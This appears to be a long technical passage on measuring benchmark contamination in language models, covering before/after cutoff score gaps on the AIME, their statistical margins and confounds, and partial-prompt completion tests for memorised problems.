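Even so, the two scores come from different teams, and this model's results vary widely between testers. Vals AI measured only 51.46% across the two exams for a preview version from September 2025 with extended reasoning turned on. If that version had scored 99% on the 2024 problems, it would have scored only about 4% on the 2025 problems, which is not believable for a model this strong. The versions or settings must have differed a great deal, and such differences could also explain some of the 28-point gap.

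## What else can create, shrink or hide the gap

The before/after gap can mislead even when one team runs both exams with the same settings. Chance or a harder later exam can create a gap without any memorisation, and a wrong cutoff date or near-perfect scores can hide extensive memorisation.

### The margin of error on 30 problems

Suppose a model can solve 90% of AIME-style problems. Its score on a particular exam will be somewhat higher or lower, depending on which problems the exam contains. The standard error is the typical size of this deviation. If the model gets each problem either right every time or wrong every time, then for accuracy *p* on *n* problems:

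*standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/30) = 5.5 percentage points*

The before/after gap is the difference between two such scores, so it contains both errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here that is √(5.5² + 5.5²), or 7.7 points, which makes the 95% margin about 15 points (1.96 × 7.7). It would not be unusual for a model that has memorised nothing to get 29 problems right on one exam and 25 on the other.

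Balunovic and colleagues report much smaller margins. They give GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 90.0% ± 5.4 points on AIME 2025, whereas the calculation above implies ± 10.7 for a single exam. They use the same formula but count all four attempts at each of the 30 problems separately, so *n* is 120 instead of 30, which halves the margin.

That would be right if four attempts at one problem were as informative as four different problems. But a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, and Miller warns against pooling the answers for this reason. Statisticians correct for such repetition with a factor called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the formula, here with *k* for the number of attempts per problem and *ρ* for the correlation between attempts at the same problem:

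*design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)*

If *ρ* is 0, the design effect is 1 and the 120 answers are equivalent to 120 independent ones. If *ρ* is 1, the design effect is 4, so the 120 answers are equivalent to only 30 independent ones and the margin goes back up to 10.7 points.

Answers to the same problem can be highly correlated. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored 8.4% ± 8.1 points on AIME 2026, with 32 attempts at each problem. This margin was calculated by resampling whole problems, not single answers. Treating all 960 answers as independent would have given ± 1.8 points. The ratio of the two margins implies a correlation of about 0.65.

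More attempts therefore help only up to a point, because they reduce the chance variation between attempts but not the variation due to the choice of problems. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate both. Microsoft ran several models 50 times each on AIME 2025, and the scores of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, ranged from 30% to 70%. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 63.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. Averaging 50 runs reduces the margin of error from variation between runs to less than 2 points. But the full standard error of a single run at 63.1% is 8.8 points, which leaves √(8.8² − 6.3²), or about 6.1 points, for the choice of problems. This adds a margin of error of about 12 points that more runs would not reduce.

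This second source of error, the choice of problems, doesn't matter if the question is only how well a model does on these particular 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from four models and found that averages over four attempts varied little, which supports their method for that purpose. But the before/after comparison needs the wider margin because it compares results on two different sets of problems.

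Microsoft ran DeepSeek-R1 on both exams itself, so the comparison doesn't combine scores from different teams. R1 scored 78.7% on AIME 2024 and 70.4% on AIME 2025, a gap of 8.3 points with a margin of error of about 19 points. On this evidence alone, R1 might have memorised none of the 2024 exam or a large part of it.

Chance could still explain why most of the models tested by Balunovic and colleagues did better than expected on the 2024 exam. All of them took the same two exams, so if the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, all their scores would have risen together. The results from 50 models are therefore not 50 independent tests.

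Even the 15-point margin is a little too small. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against assuming this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a model with full marks, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 30 correct answers don't prove that the model would never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, which puts the accuracy of a model with 30 out of 30 between 88.6% and 100%. Combining two Wilson intervals for a model that scores 90% on both exams gives a margin of about 17 points on the difference.

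### How many problems would be enough

Suppose that a model would score 95% on exams it has seen and 85% on new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs the following number of problems on each side:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.10² ≈ 137*

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this kind of calculation. About 140 problems on each side of the cutoff is nearly five years of AIMEs, and the model will be out of use by the time five new years' exams exist. With one year on each side, the chance of detecting the 10-point difference is about one in four.

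Many older exams are available, but adding them to the comparison helps very little. With 30 old problems and 30 new ones, a model that scores 95% on the old ones must score about 26 points lower on the new ones for the test to detect the drop four times out of five. With 900 old problems and 30 new ones, the drop must still be about 23 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new exam.

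Two other steps help more. One is to attempt each problem many times, which helps if the model's failures are partly random. This seems true of some strong models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that GPT-5 solved each of the hardest AIME 2025 problems at least once in four attempts. In an example by Miller, where the chances of success on different problems are spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeated attempts can remove up to two-thirds of the variance.

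The other is to combine contests. Balunovic and colleagues use four final-answer contests from 2025 for their main results, and these have 130 problems in total, close to the required number. But each contest needs an older edition for comparison, and a model may have seen far more of the AIME than of the others. The combined gap could then understate how much AIME material the model has memorised.

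### Equally hard for whom?

An exam that is harder for students isn't always harder for models to the same degree, though a tester who uses students' results to correct for difficulty assumes it is. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a commentary on the AIME I problems, gives two examples. Problem 4 asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, which factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*) = 0. One factor gives 51 pairs and the other gives 67, but (0, 0) is in both lists, so the answer is 117. Some students counted it twice and answered 118, but the leading models did not. On problem 9, the best students could use a geometric insight to avoid a long calculation, whereas the models that solved it did the calculation.

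A single trap has a modest effect. If it made four in ten students miss a problem they would otherwise have solved, the average score across all students on that 15-problem exam would fall by 2.7 percentage points. A trap in the 2025 exam makes it look harder than it was for models, so the correction hides some of their advantage on the 2024 exam. A trap in the 2024 exam would exaggerate that advantage.

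Research on other contests also suggests a mismatch between what people and models find hard. *M3Kang* (2026) reports no significant correlation between models' and young students' performance on 114 Kangaroo contest problems, though many of the problems include pictures and the contestants are much younger than AIME students. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025), a study of university-level problems, suggests that models may do well on problems that people find hard because of long calculations or the knowledge they require.

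On the AIME itself, people and models agree at least roughly about which problems are hard. Epoch AI grouped the 2025 problems by ratings of how hard they are for people. The best models solved more than 95% in each group up to problem 13, but GPT-5, the best on problems 14 and 15, solved only 69% of those. This is good evidence against the idea that human difficulty is irrelevant to models. But the correction requires people and models to agree on which *year* is harder, and this result does not establish that.

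Models' scores can vary widely from year to year. Microsoft tested several models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* notes that most did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams. The 1994 problems had been public for three decades, so lack of exposure probably doesn't explain that drop. Part of it may be chance, because there was only one 15-problem exam that year. The 2025 exam may also have been hard for models, so its novelty may not fully explain their lower scores.

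A comparison that includes AIME 2026 points the same way. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives results for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model released in late 2025. Averaged over three sets of eight attempts, it scored 70.1% on AIME 2024, 65.6% on AIME 2025 and 71.1% on AIME 2026. Its score was 5.5 points higher on the 2026 exam than on the 2025 one, even though the 2026 exam took place after the model's release. A second model in the same tests, Qwen3-1.7B, scored two points lower on the 2026 exam than on the 2025 one. The two results suggest different corrections for exam difficulty, although both differences are small enough to be chance.

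Some drops are too large for either explanation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, averaged 40% on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 1% on the 30 from 2025. Every AIME starts with fairly easy problems, so a model that could solve 40% of the older problems unaided should solve several of the easy ones from 2025, even if the older exams were easier on average. Some kind of familiarity with the older problems explains the drop much better.

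### Runs that never finish

The argument's third premise is that nothing else affecting the score differs between the two exams. Giving a model the same token limit on both does not guarantee this, because the limit can affect the score on one exam much more than on the other. A study from July 2026 found a gap of this kind in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave the model 200 problems from the 1983–2024 exams and all 30 from 2025. They limited each run to 10,000 tokens. Many runs reached that limit, often because the model had started repeating itself.

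| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 200 | 30 |
| Runs that finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Correct among finished runs | 90.3% | 100% |
| Correct among unfinished runs | 6.6% | 0% |
| Correct overall | 58.5% | 36.7% |

The before/after gap is 21.8 points, slightly more than its 95% margin of about 19. To find where it comes from, let *f* be the share of runs that finish, and *c* and *u* the accuracy of finished and unfinished runs. Then:

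*score = f × c + (1 − f) × u*

For the older problems, the score is 0.620 × 0.903 + 0.380 × 0.066 = 0.585. If only the share of finished runs changes to its 2025 value, the score becomes 0.367 × 0.903 + 0.633 × 0.066 = 0.373. This drop from 58.5% to 37.3% accounts for 21.2 of the 21.8 points. The changes in accuracy nearly cancel out. Finished runs were more accurate in 2025, which adds 3.5 points to that year's score, and unfinished runs were less accurate, which takes away 4.2.

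Oladri and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not the main cause of the model's results, because the model was right whenever it finished a 2025 problem. They attribute the lower share of finished runs to harder or less familiar problems. But memorisation could also help a model finish, because a model that has memorised the answer, or the key step of a published solution, has less to work out and is less likely to get stuck. The calculation shows that the gap comes from unfinished runs, but it doesn't show why fewer runs finished on the new exam.

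In one place, they do suggest that the model partly remembered five answers. These came from the 76 unfinished runs on the older problems, while none of the 19 unfinished runs on the 2025 exam gave the right answer. The numbers are too small to support this suggestion. If the true rate were 6.6% on both exams, there would still be a 27% chance of no correct answers in 19 runs.

The model could also have reached those five answers by solving the problems. The marking script searched each output for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and finally for a number. A model might already have found the right answer and been checking it when it reached the limit. In an earlier test on the same 200 problems, 18.2% of unfinished runs were correct on problems 1–5, 11.1% on problems 6–10 and none of 41 on problems 11–15. We would expect this pattern if the model had worked out some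 of the easier answers before getting stuck.

Lucky answers occur on new problems too. Lemmata mentions that OpenAI's o1 once gave the right answer to problem 14 of the 2025 AIME I after completely wrong reasoning. The model came out before the exam, so it cannot have remembered the answer.

The 10,000-token limit was low for this kind of model. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, the two small reasoning models averaged about 17,000 to 19,000 tokens per AIME problem. Oladri and colleagues also had the model always choose the most probable next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. A higher limit and DeepSeek's recommended settings might change the gap considerably. Any before-and-after comparison should at least report how many runs finished on each exam.

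### When the questions are newly written

Some tests find no drop after the cutoff even though the material they use was probably in the training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) studied this by making different kinds of questions from the same research papers. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv, a public preprint archive, between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions based on theorems in the papers, and each question had a single answer that took at least five steps to reach. After automatic filtering and a manual check, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

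Eight models from four developers answered the questions. Their accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs than on questions from older papers (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). If having read the older papers had helped the models, their accuracy should have been lower on the newer ones. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. It fell in the other two, both in mathematics, by 5.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 3.5 points for o3-mini.

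The interval is probably too narrow, because Zhang and colleagues treat the 16 results as independent although the models answered the same questions. They cannot fully explain the rise, but suggest that newer papers may include more trivial results, which lead to easier questions. If so, the easier questions could be hiding a small drop caused by memorisation.

They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from each paper's abstract, and had another model judge the answers. All three models they tested on 400 of the papers were less accurate on those from after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 for Llama-4-Scout. Three other models, tested on papers from an earlier benchmark, dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. These drops are small, and filling in a missing term tests knowledge of the field's vocabulary as well as memory of the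 abstract. Still, accuracy dropped on the fill-in-the-blank questions but not on the other kind of question made from the same papers.

The experiment most relevant to the AIME used LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier researchers had found a clear drop after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems, changing names, settings and test values but keeping the method of solution. An array of numbers might become a list of weights. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the drop on the original problems but no clear drop on the rewritten ones.

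Rewriting had a less consistent effect on multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's drop after the cutoff shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0 and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 2.7 to 0.6, while GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8. A model cannot work out a news event it has never read about, so some of the drop should remain however the question is worded.

To see whether models connect the questions to the original papers, Zhang and colleagues studied OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model with public training data. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects a given answer. Among 10,000 documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the newly written ones. It ranked in the top three for 100% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and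 25% of the new ones. A strong link is expected for the fill-in-the-blank questions, since each contains most of the paper's abstract. The low figures for the new questions are more informative, because they show that a model's answers to questions about a paper can depend little on that paper even when the model trained on it.

These findings cast little doubt on a gap found on the AIME. Testers normally give models AIME problems in their original wording, so these are more like the original LiveCodeBench problems than the rewritten ones. If rewriting removed the drop by lowering scores on the older problems, that would even support memorisation as the cause. Testers can reword problems to check for memorisation, although this can miss cases where a model recalls the answer.

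The findings matter more for tests that show no gap. Zhang and colleagues stress that a model can be contaminated even if its score doesn't drop. Dekoninck and colleagues took consistent scores on ArXivMath and their other research-level tests as a sign that their precautions worked. But ArXivMath questions are also newly written from papers, so its scores might have been just as consistent if models had trained on those papers.

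### Wrong dates and extra practice

The comparison also depends on knowing when a model's training data ends, and published dates can conflict. Zhang and colleagues list October 2023 as the cutoff for DeepSeek-R1. Oladri and colleagues give July 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The 2024 AIME took place between the two dates. If R1's training data included nothing from after October 2023, R1 cannot have memorised the 2024 exam, and its 8.3-point gap must have another cause. But the cutoff often applies only to the web data used in pretraining, and a developer may add newer contest problems later.

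Wrong dates usually make the gap smaller. If a model has already seen half the problems that a tester counts as new, the measured gap is about half its true size. The same is true if the model has not seen half the problems counted as old. A closed model could also change between an exam and the test, though Balunovic and colleagues consider this risk minimal for their own results because they test models soon after the exam.

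Training on contest-style problems can shrink the gap without removing anything the model has memorised. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by training Phi-4-reasoning further on about 6,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 74.6% to 81.3% on AIME 2024, and from 63.1% to 78.0% on AIME 2025, which took place after Microsoft had finalised the training data. The gap fell from 11.5 points to 3.3. Microsoft had also chosen the version of the model with the best AIME 2024 score, which should, if anything, have widened the gap.

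Most of this follows from the formula for the gap, *m*(1 − *a*), where *m* is the share of the older exam whose answers the model has memorised and *a* is the share of problems it can solve unaided. If memorisation caused the first model's whole 11.5-point gap, its *m* was about 31%. With the same *m* and an *a* of 78.0%, the second model's gap should be 6.9 points. Its measured gap was 3.3 points, and chance could easily account for the difference. The second model could therefore have memorised just as much as the first, even though its scores alone might suggest that it had memorised very little.

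Training on similar problems can also create a gap. Collections of training problems draw on past contests, so they may contain more near-duplicates of old AIME problems than of new ones. A model trained on them could do better on old exams without having memorised anything specific to those exams. If the training problems resemble old and new exams equally, both scores rise and no gap appears, even if the model is much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics.

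### When both scores are near 100%

Saturation is the most serious limit for current frontier models. Balunovic and colleagues expected final-answer contests to become saturated perhaps as early as 2026, and they were right about the AIME. LLM Stats' *AIME 2025*, a collection of published results, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 100% and an average of about 80% across 113 models.

A model that can solve 98% of AIME problems unaided and has also memorised every answer on an older exam would score 100% on that exam and 98% on a new one. That two-point gap is 0.6 of a problem on a 30-problem exam. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 385 problems from older exams and 385 from new ones, or nearly 13 years of each. A model with the same ability and no memorised answers would score 98% on both, and no realistic comparison of AIME scores could distinguish the two models.

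Restricting the comparison to the hardest problems leaves more room for a gap but far fewer problems, since Epoch AI's hardest AIME category has only four per year. Another option is to weaken the model by limiting how much it reasons. Balunovic and colleagues measured o4-mini at 91.7% on AIME 2025 with high reasoning effort and 61.7% with low effort. If a model with these abilities had memorised a third of an older exam, its gap would be about 3 points at high effort and 13 at low effort. The margin of error would grow proportionally less, from about 14 points to 25, so the gap would be easier to detect at low effort but still too small to establish from a single pair of exams.

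## Asking the model to complete a problem from its opening words

In the partial-prompt test, the tester gives the model the opening words of a problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest. A model that wasn't trained on the problem would have to guess its numbers, so an accurate continuation is evidence of verbatim recall, even if the model could easily have solved the problem. This makes the test useful for models that score close to 100% on every exam, because their scores show very little about what they have memorised.

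### How the test works

Researchers usually run the test in three steps.

1. Cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words.
2. Give the model the first part as plain text, with no instructions, and let it continue with the most probable token at every step.
3. Compare the continuation with the missing part of the problem.

Take this invented problem in the style of the AIME, which has 36 words:

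> A bag contains 5 red and 7 blue marbles. Ana draws three at random without replacement. The probability that exactly two are red is *m/n*, where *m* and *n* are relatively prime positive integers. Find *m+n*.

With a 40% prefix, the text stops at "Ana draws three at random", and the model has to supply the whole question. With a 60% prefix, it stops at "exactly two", and 15 words are missing. With an 80% prefix, the model has to supply only "*n* are relatively prime positive integers. Find *m+n*."

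The stricter way to score the test is exact match, which counts a success only if the continuation begins with the missing words. The looser way is ROUGE-L, which gives credit for partial overlap. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the tester trims the continuation to the length of the missing part, then:

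*ROUGE-L = words in the longest common subsequence / words in the missing part*

Suppose the model continues the 60% prefix with "are blue" instead of "are red" and gets everything else right. This isn't an exact match, but 14 of the 15 words agree, so ROUGE-L is 0.93. That is well above 0.75, a common threshold for suspecting memorisation, even though the model gets the colour wrong and matches mostly stock phrases.

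In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) introduced an early version of the test for closed models. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the name of a dataset and the first part of one of its items, and asked for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset. They also asked without naming the dataset, because the name should help only a model that has seen the data. They tried ten items from each part of seven language datasets, and treated a part as contaminated if the model reproduced one item exactly or two almost exactly.

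GPT-4's classifications of which completions counted as matches agreed with those of human experts in 27 of 28 cases. But the experts read the same completions, so their agreement doesn't show that a match comes from training data. A better check was to deliberately train GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets. It then produced at least one exact match from each.

### Problems that Qwen models can recite

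The best-known results for mathematics come from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that Alibaba trained specially for mathematics, and Meta's Llama3.1-8B, which is about the same size. One of their test sets was MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly.

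| | 40% prefix | 60% prefix | 80% prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B on AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B on AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for more than half of MATH-500 and for 6 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024. It did so for none of the problems from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. If problems from both years had been equally easy to complete, the chance of all six successes coming from 2024 would be about 1%.

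Wu and colleagues also tested whether models gave the right answer after seeing only part of a problem. Over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 with the full text and 14.2% with only the first 40% of the words. On AIME 2025, the same cut reduced its accuracy from 6.9% to zero. This measure also gives occasional false positives. Llama3.1-8B got one AIME 2025 problem right from the first 40% of its text, through faulty reasoning that happened to end in the correct number.

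One AIME 2024 problem asks for the largest possible real part of an expression in a complex number *z*. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, was given the text only up to the coefficient 75 + 117*i*. Its published response supplied the other coefficient, 96 + 144*i*, and the condition that *z* has absolute value 4. It then correctly reduced the problem to maximising 324 cos *θ* − 432 sin *θ* and gave the right answer, 540. The problem was clearly in the model's training data, but the model may still have calculated the answer rather than recalled it.

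The other problem asks how many triples of non-negative integers satisfy two equations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced both equations, although the prompt included neither. It then proposed a Python program to search for the triples and gave the output as 601, although it could not run code. The program would have had to check about 45,000 cases. A short proof starts by showing that one of the three numbers must be 100, but the model wrote none of it. The correct answer without any derivation suggests that the model had memorised 601 along with the problem.

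A model might do well on this test just because it is good at finishing questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of them exactly, a Llama model 19.9% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12.5%. So a general ability to complete text does not explain the Qwen models' large advantage on older mathematics problems. But the Llama model's success rate also suggests that many short endings are easy to guess.

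### Training with random rewards

Wu and colleagues used the test to explain a strange result from reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded selected wrong answers and by 29.1 when they rewarded correct ones. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

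The gains were much smaller on new problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, the alternatives to correct rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. With so few problems, these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent with the training helping the model recall older exams.

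Random rewards can have a consistent effect even though they should push a token's probability down as often as up. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a part of the training method that restricts how far a token's probability can move in one update, for example to within 20% of its old value. Above the upper limit, only pushes down have an effect, and below the lower limit, only pushes up do. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. The token can therefore receive the one-sided pushes up but never the one-sided pushes down, so over many updates the model does more of whatever it was already likely to do.

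Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about how training with spurious rewards affected the model. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the training, its answers on MATH-500 were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. The training increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Wu and colleagues argue that the training mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

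To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so that no model could have seen the problems before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five and ten steps. Correct rewards improved its results steadily. Random rewards produced only small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on the ten-step problems. Rewards that favoured worse answers made performance collapse.

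This supports their explanation but doesn't settle the question, because evaluating an arithmetic expression is very different from solving a contest problem, and a habit such as writing code could help more with one than the other. The prompt's format also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues gave it the plain question, but only 50.6% when they used its chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Training that only accustomed the model to the template could therefore add about 20 points, close to the whole gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign of recall, but an unfamiliar format can lower a model's score whether or not it has memorised the answers.

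Later work has found that random rewards can raise scores without any leaked problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems. In one version of the model, which initially scored 13.5%, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, though four runs accounted for most of the gain. Results varied widely across twelve versions from the same stage of the model's training, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Still, contamination can't be the only way that random rewards raise a score.

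*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues against contamination as the cause, but less convincingly. Its training problems came partly from the AMC and the AIME, and it treats them as clean because Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources don't include the collections they came from. But a model that can recite AIME problems must have seen them somewhere, even if the list omits the source. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards, describes the dispute as unresolved. However it is resolved, the completions are evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorised some AIME 2024 problems.

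### Endings that any model could guess

Tu and colleagues describe the test as high-precision, meaning that it rarely raises a false alarm. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) measured how often it does. Anand ran the test on seven small open models and treated the AIME 2025 and 2026 problems as true negatives, meaning problems the models could not have been trained on. Three of the models came out after the 2025 exam and might have been trained on it, so he also reports the 2026 results separately.

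Exact match produced no false alarms with 40% and 60% prefixes, but with an 80% prefix it wrongly flagged 8.6% of the 420 combinations of model and problem. On AIME 2026 alone, it wrongly flagged 6.2%, and every model had at least one false alarm. The looser ROUGE-L threshold of 0.75 gave false alarms in 2.1% of cases with a 60% prefix and 13.1% with an 80% prefix.

Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find *m+n*". Answers must be integers, so when the natural answer is a fraction *m/n*, the required answer is usually the sum *m+n*. Given the first 80% of the marble problem, anyone who has read a few AIME papers could fill in the ending. Given only the first 60%, the model also has to predict that the question is about red marbles, and real AIME problems usually have more details at this point that are hard to guess.

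The absence of false alarms at 60% is reassuring, but the true rate could be higher than Anand's 95% interval suggests. The interval's upper limit of 0.9% treats the 420 results as independent, although they come from seven models tested on the same 60 problems. If the models' results always agreed on each problem, the upper limit would be about 6%.

MATH-500 is more prone to false alarms because many of its problems are short. For 36% of them, a 60% prefix leaves eight words or fewer to complete. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROUGE-L flagged 31.5% of problems with these short endings and 5.5% of those missing at least 25 words. Some of this difference could reflect real memory, since a model that partly remembers a problem is more likely to get eight words right than 25. But ROUGE-L also flagged short endings more often for all five models from outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, and it flagged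 none of their long endings.

Anand compared the continuations with the endings of other MATH-500 problems of similar length and found that shared stock phrasing accounted for only 21% of the flags. More often, the opening of the problem largely determines how it ends, for example when the last words repeat a quantity already defined.

Comparing models can help identify these cases, because an ending that is easy to guess should be easy for all of them. Anand counted a flag as specific to a model if that model's ROUGE-L was at least 0.75 while the median for models from other families was below 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary flag rate on MATH-500 rose from 13.0% with a 40% prefix to 35.8% with an 80% prefix, but the specific rate rose only from 9.8% to 12.0%. The specific rate was between 0.2% and 3.4% for all models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. This is good evidence that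 the Qwen2.5-Instruct models have memorised problems that the others haven't.

For the AIME, however, such a comparison could filter out real cases of memorisation. Most developers train on similar public web pages, so several model families may have memorised the same famous problem. If they all complete it, the method classifies the ending as easy to guess. It therefore detects only what one model has memorised and the others haven't, which may be only part of what that model has memorised from the exam.

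Anand's results do not undermine the main findings of Wu and colleagues. On MATH-500 with a 60% prefix, the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family made exact matches on only 1.2% to 3.0% of problems, so guessing can't explain a match rate of 54.6%. The six AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed from a 60% prefix are also hard to explain without memorisation. Its 17 completions from an 80% prefix are weaker evidence, because it also completed five AIME 2025 problems that it could not have seen. Anand recommends using prefixes of at most 60%, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and always reporting the false-alarm rate on new problems in the same style.

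### Models that no longer recite

The test can also miss memorisation. Anand tested the 1.5B and 7B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math models further on text written by the larger R1. The base model of the 7B version had recited 54.6% of MATH-500 from a 60% prefix. The further training removed nearly all of this recitation, and Anand got exact completions of only 2.6% from the distilled model with the same prefix.

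Distillation may have removed the models' memory of the problems, in which case the negative result is correct. Or the models may have kept the answers and useful steps but lost the tendency to continue a problem word for word. Anand says the result is consistent with the test having missed memorisation but does not prove that it did, because he did not measure whether the distilled models still benefit from having seen the problems.

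Wu and colleagues found the same change on the AIME. Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, completed 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. Qwen3-14B, the version trained further for conversation and reasoning, completed none. The smaller 4B and 8B models also went from several completions to none. With the full problems and no chat template, Qwen3-14B averaged 25.8% on AIME 2024 and 22.5% on AIME 2025. That is a difference of one problem, which is too small to show whether the model still had an advantage on the 2024 exam.

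Anand also tried to compare Olmo 3's completions with the problems it had seen in training. Its training data is public but not searchable in the way he needed, so he searched the data of its predecessor, OLMo-2. Of the 346 MATH-500 problems long enough for the search, 183 shared a 15-word passage with that data. The test flagged Olmo 3 on only 1 of the 28 problems found in a large collection of ordinary web text, and on 16 of the 163 he didn't find anywhere in the data. The flags seem to come from endings that are easy to guess. This is only indirect evidence about whether the test misses problems a model has seen, because Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark problems from the later stages of its training, and nobody knows exactly which ones it saw.

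### What the test can say about closed models

All the AIME results above come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the test is harder to run on closed frontier models. Their developers usually offer access only through a chat format and have trained the models to respond to requests instead of continuing a text. If such a model is given half a problem, it may ask for the rest, or invent a different ending and solve that.

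Using a chat template can hide much of what a model has memorised. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 40% of each AIME 2024 problem as plain text, it gave the right answer in 14.2% of attempts. When they used the chat template, the same model did so in only 1.3%.

Closed models may also refuse to reproduce published text. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an older method, asking the model to list the first items of a dataset. GPT-4 never produced the items, probably because of filters against reproducing copyrighted material. When they used their own method and supplied the start of an item, they did get matches from GPT-4. A suitable prompt can therefore work on a closed model, although this was in 2023 and developers have changed their safeguards since.

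A model may give the rest of the problem in its own words, and exact match would then miss a problem that the model remembers well. A looser score would catch more of these cases but also accept more guesses. One solution is to check only details that the opening doesn't determine, such as the coefficient 96 + 144*i*. If a model produces several such numbers without access to web search, coincidence is very unlikely, however it words the rest.

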